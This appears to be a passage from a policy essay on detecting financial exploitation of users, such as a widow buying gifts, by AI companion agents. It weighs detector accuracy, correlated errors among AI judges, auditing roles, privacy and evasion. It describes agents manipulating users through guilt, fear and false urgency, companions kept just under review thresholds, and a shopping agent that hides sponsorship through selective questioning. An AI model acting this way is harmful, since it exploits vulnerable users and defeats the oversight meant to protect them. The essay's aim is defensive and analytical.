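| One check | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Two independent checks | 640 | about 500 | 56% |
| Two checks that share half their false alarms | 640 | 4,995 | 11% |

Research suggests that shared mistakes among language models are a serious problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models answered the same 51 incorrectly. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have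 been less than one. The best single model did about as well as the panel, or better.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more mistakes when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. As models become more accurate, checking one model's judgment with another may therefore become less useful. Neither paper tested models on detecting exploitation, but it would be optimistic to assume that their mistakes are more independent on that task.

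The checks would work better if each used a different kind of evidence, for example payment records for one and chats for the other. Even these overlap, because a happily devoted user may write affectionately and also spend a lot, which would set off both checks. Talking with the user is probably the best way to distinguish that person from the widow.

The result also depends on whom the software examines. If 1 in 100 users were exploited instead of 1 in 1,000, a flag from the single check would be right about 45% of the time. Exploitation is presumably more common among people whose payments have risen sharply relative to their income, so it would make sense to check payments first, even though the legal test starts with the relationship. This order would miss someone who had paid nothing so far but was about to give away their savings, so a very large transfer would need its own check before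 it went through.

### Can a language model read the chats?

Nobody seems to have measured how well software identifies users whom an AI agent has financially exploited. Researchers have tested how well software detects dependence and manipulation, two elements of undue influence.

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each of their 14 behaviours, and 12 met their standard in at least one version. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real examples found, and has a maximum of 1. The best detector scored 0.93 for emotional deference to the AI, 0.78 for emotional dependence and 0.70 for treating the AI as a genuine companion. No detector found any example of users saying they had no need to talk to other people, or of compulsive return to the app. This was a very small test, with only six examples of these two behaviours, but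 a judge would particularly want to know whether a user was isolated.

The scores come from samples in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the full set, deference appeared in only 87 of 12,726 user messages. If 93% of the deference detector's flags were right in the sample, and it found 93% of the examples there, only about a quarter of its flags would be right at the rate in the full set. The true share may be a little higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the sample.

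Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The models' severity ratings matched the person's about 75% of the time, and ratings from the model used for the main analysis were within one level 96% of the time. That level of agreement is reasonable for estimating how common a problem is, but a difference of one level could decide whether a particular user gets a refund. To save money, the researchers first used a cheaper model to screen out harmless conversations. In a trial, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. An operator that screened its users' conversations the same way would miss those cases.

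Manipulation is harder to judge than dependence. Akbulut and colleagues had a model look for eight cues in an AI's messages: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning others, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The model was 94.8% accurate on clear examples. On difficult cases, chosen from messages that an earlier version had flagged, accuracy fell to 57.3%, and about 30% of its flags were wrong.

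People also disagreed about those difficult cases. Experts agreed only slightly with the model (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no better than chance with laypeople, so it is unclear how often the model was wrong and how often there was no settled answer. The researchers validated the model only on conversations about public policy, so its accuracy on sales talk is unknown.

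*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Two trained people rated how manipulative 17 conversations were on a five-point scale, and agreed exactly on 35% of them. A model's ratings were moderately correlated with human ones (r = 0.57). Even so, ratings of manipulation and ratings of whether the AI was pursuing a hidden incentive both separated the manipulative conversations almost perfectly from the comparison conversations. The hidden-incentive ratings averaged 4.54 for the manipulative conversations and 1.42 for the others. The raters could apparently recognise manipulation in these conversations, even when they disagreed about its degree.

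In a test based on undue influence, the important facts are whether the agent promoted the payment and whether the user trusted the agent. Software may be able to find evidence of both, and it doesn't have to grade how manipulative a message is. A person would judge whether the user decided freely.

### Who should run the test?

The operator has the best evidence, because it can see the widow's chats, her gifts and its own instructions to the agent. But it also has the strongest incentive to miss undue influence, since every correct alarm costs it revenue. It chooses how sensitive the software is, and could easily defend a weak setting by pointing to the false positives a stricter one would produce.

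| Who runs the test | What they can see | What they can't see | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chats, purchases and system instructions | The user's income, and spending elsewhere | Loses sales when it stops a payment |
| Bank | Income, savings and payments to many companies | Chats, and often what the customer bought | Little from the sale, but investigations and complaints cost money |
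| App store | Purchases in many apps, including repeated small ones | Chats, income and payments made outside the store | Usually takes a share of each sale |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the law or a contract gives access to | Payments as they happen | Earns fees, and may fear losing a client |

A bank could calculate that the widow was spending 12.5% of her income through an app store, but might not know that she was buying gifts for a companion. The store could count the gifts, but couldn't compare her spending on them with her pension. It could still help without much information, for example by showing every user a yearly total for each app. However, it has a reason not to examine the spending closely, because it takes a share of the sales.

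An outside auditor could run tests that no single customer's records allow. Liu points out that a company can't detect steering from its sales figures, because sales rise both when an agent finds customers a better match and when it talks them into a worse one. An auditor could replay conversations with and without the commercial instructions. It could also check a random sample of unflagged users to estimate how many exploited people the software misses, which an operator has little reason to do itself.

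It would probably be best to divide the work. Stores and banks would total the payments, and the operator would have to explain the unusual ones from its own records. The auditor would check the software's error rates and a sample of the explanations. Someone other than the operator should choose the auditor, even if the operator pays. Otherwise the auditor would have much the same conflict of interest as the solicitors whom banks sent to advise wives.

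People would still need to review the remaining cases. If each review took two hours, the 10,790 alarms from the single check would take about 21,600 hours, or roughly 12 full-time staff for a year. The approximately 1,140 alarms left after two independent checks would take about 2,300 hours. A large company could afford either, but a small one might be tempted to let the software decide.

### Privacy, paternalism and evasion

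Somebody may have to read very private conversations to find the widow. Nguyen and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that companies could reuse signs of dependence to personalise their products or increase engagement. A dishonest sales department would find a list of users who can't refuse their companion very valuable. The law would have to forbid such reuse, and the operator should keep the test results away from anyone who sets sales targets.

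Starting with payment totals would reduce the intrusion, because nobody would need to read the contented subscriber's chats. The few remaining users' chats could stay with the operator. Nguyen and colleagues ran open models on their own computers to avoid sending donated conversations to an AI company, and an auditor could do something similar on the operator's premises. The bank should receive at most a request to check a payment, without the conversation behind it.

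Some users will want no record of their chats. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests letting them choose conversations that disappear after a set time, but this would also destroy evidence of undue influence. The operator could partly solve this by keeping its system instructions and a record of every purchase its agent promoted, even after deleting what the user wrote. These records would show who first mentioned the gifts, but not how much the user trusted the agent.

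The charge of paternalism is fair if a false alarm cuts someone off from a relationship they value. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify serious measures. On this principle, the operator could show every user a running total without any alarm. A single alarm might be enough to stop the companion from promoting gifts for a month. It would matter little that 93% of such alarms were wrong, since the wrongly flagged users could still talk to the companion and buy whatever they wanted. A person would have to review the case before the operator blocked a payment or telephoned a relative.

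Pausing the agent's selling is also easier to defend than pausing the user's spending, because it restricts the party that profits, as the doctrine does. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* concludes that a loyal agent asked to recommend a vape could warn the user about the risks and still provide the information, because it is an adviser and not a moral authority. The widow could likewise see her $4,200 total, away from the companion, and decide to continue. Her decision would be stronger evidence that she chose freely if someone independent had talked to her first.

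Operators would find ways around any fixed threshold. If gifts worth 10% of a user's income triggered a review, the companion could encourage the widow to stop at 19 gifts a month, or 9.5% of her income. The operator could also sell $100 packs of coins for buying gifts, so that the payment records no longer showed what she bought or what the companion had just said, or it might split the charges between two companies. A reviewer should therefore be free to examine payments below the threshold, add up payments to related companies, and select some users for review at random.

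Instructions that look clean can also mislead an auditor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes a shopping agent that asks mainly about features where the sponsored product is strong. The user answers truthfully, and a separate model, given no information about the sponsorship, recommends the product that best fits those answers. But the user might have cared more about something the agent never asked about. An auditor who read only the recommending model's instructions would find nothing wrong, so the auditor would need the instructions for the whole service, including the part that chooses the questions. The experiment used simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how much real ones would lose.

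The burden of proof makes evasion less rewarding. An operator that splits payments, deletes its sales records or hides a motive in another part of the system may avoid detection by the software for a while. But if the widow or her family later challenged the gifts and a court presumed undue influence, the operator would have to explain the gifts without any records it had deleted.
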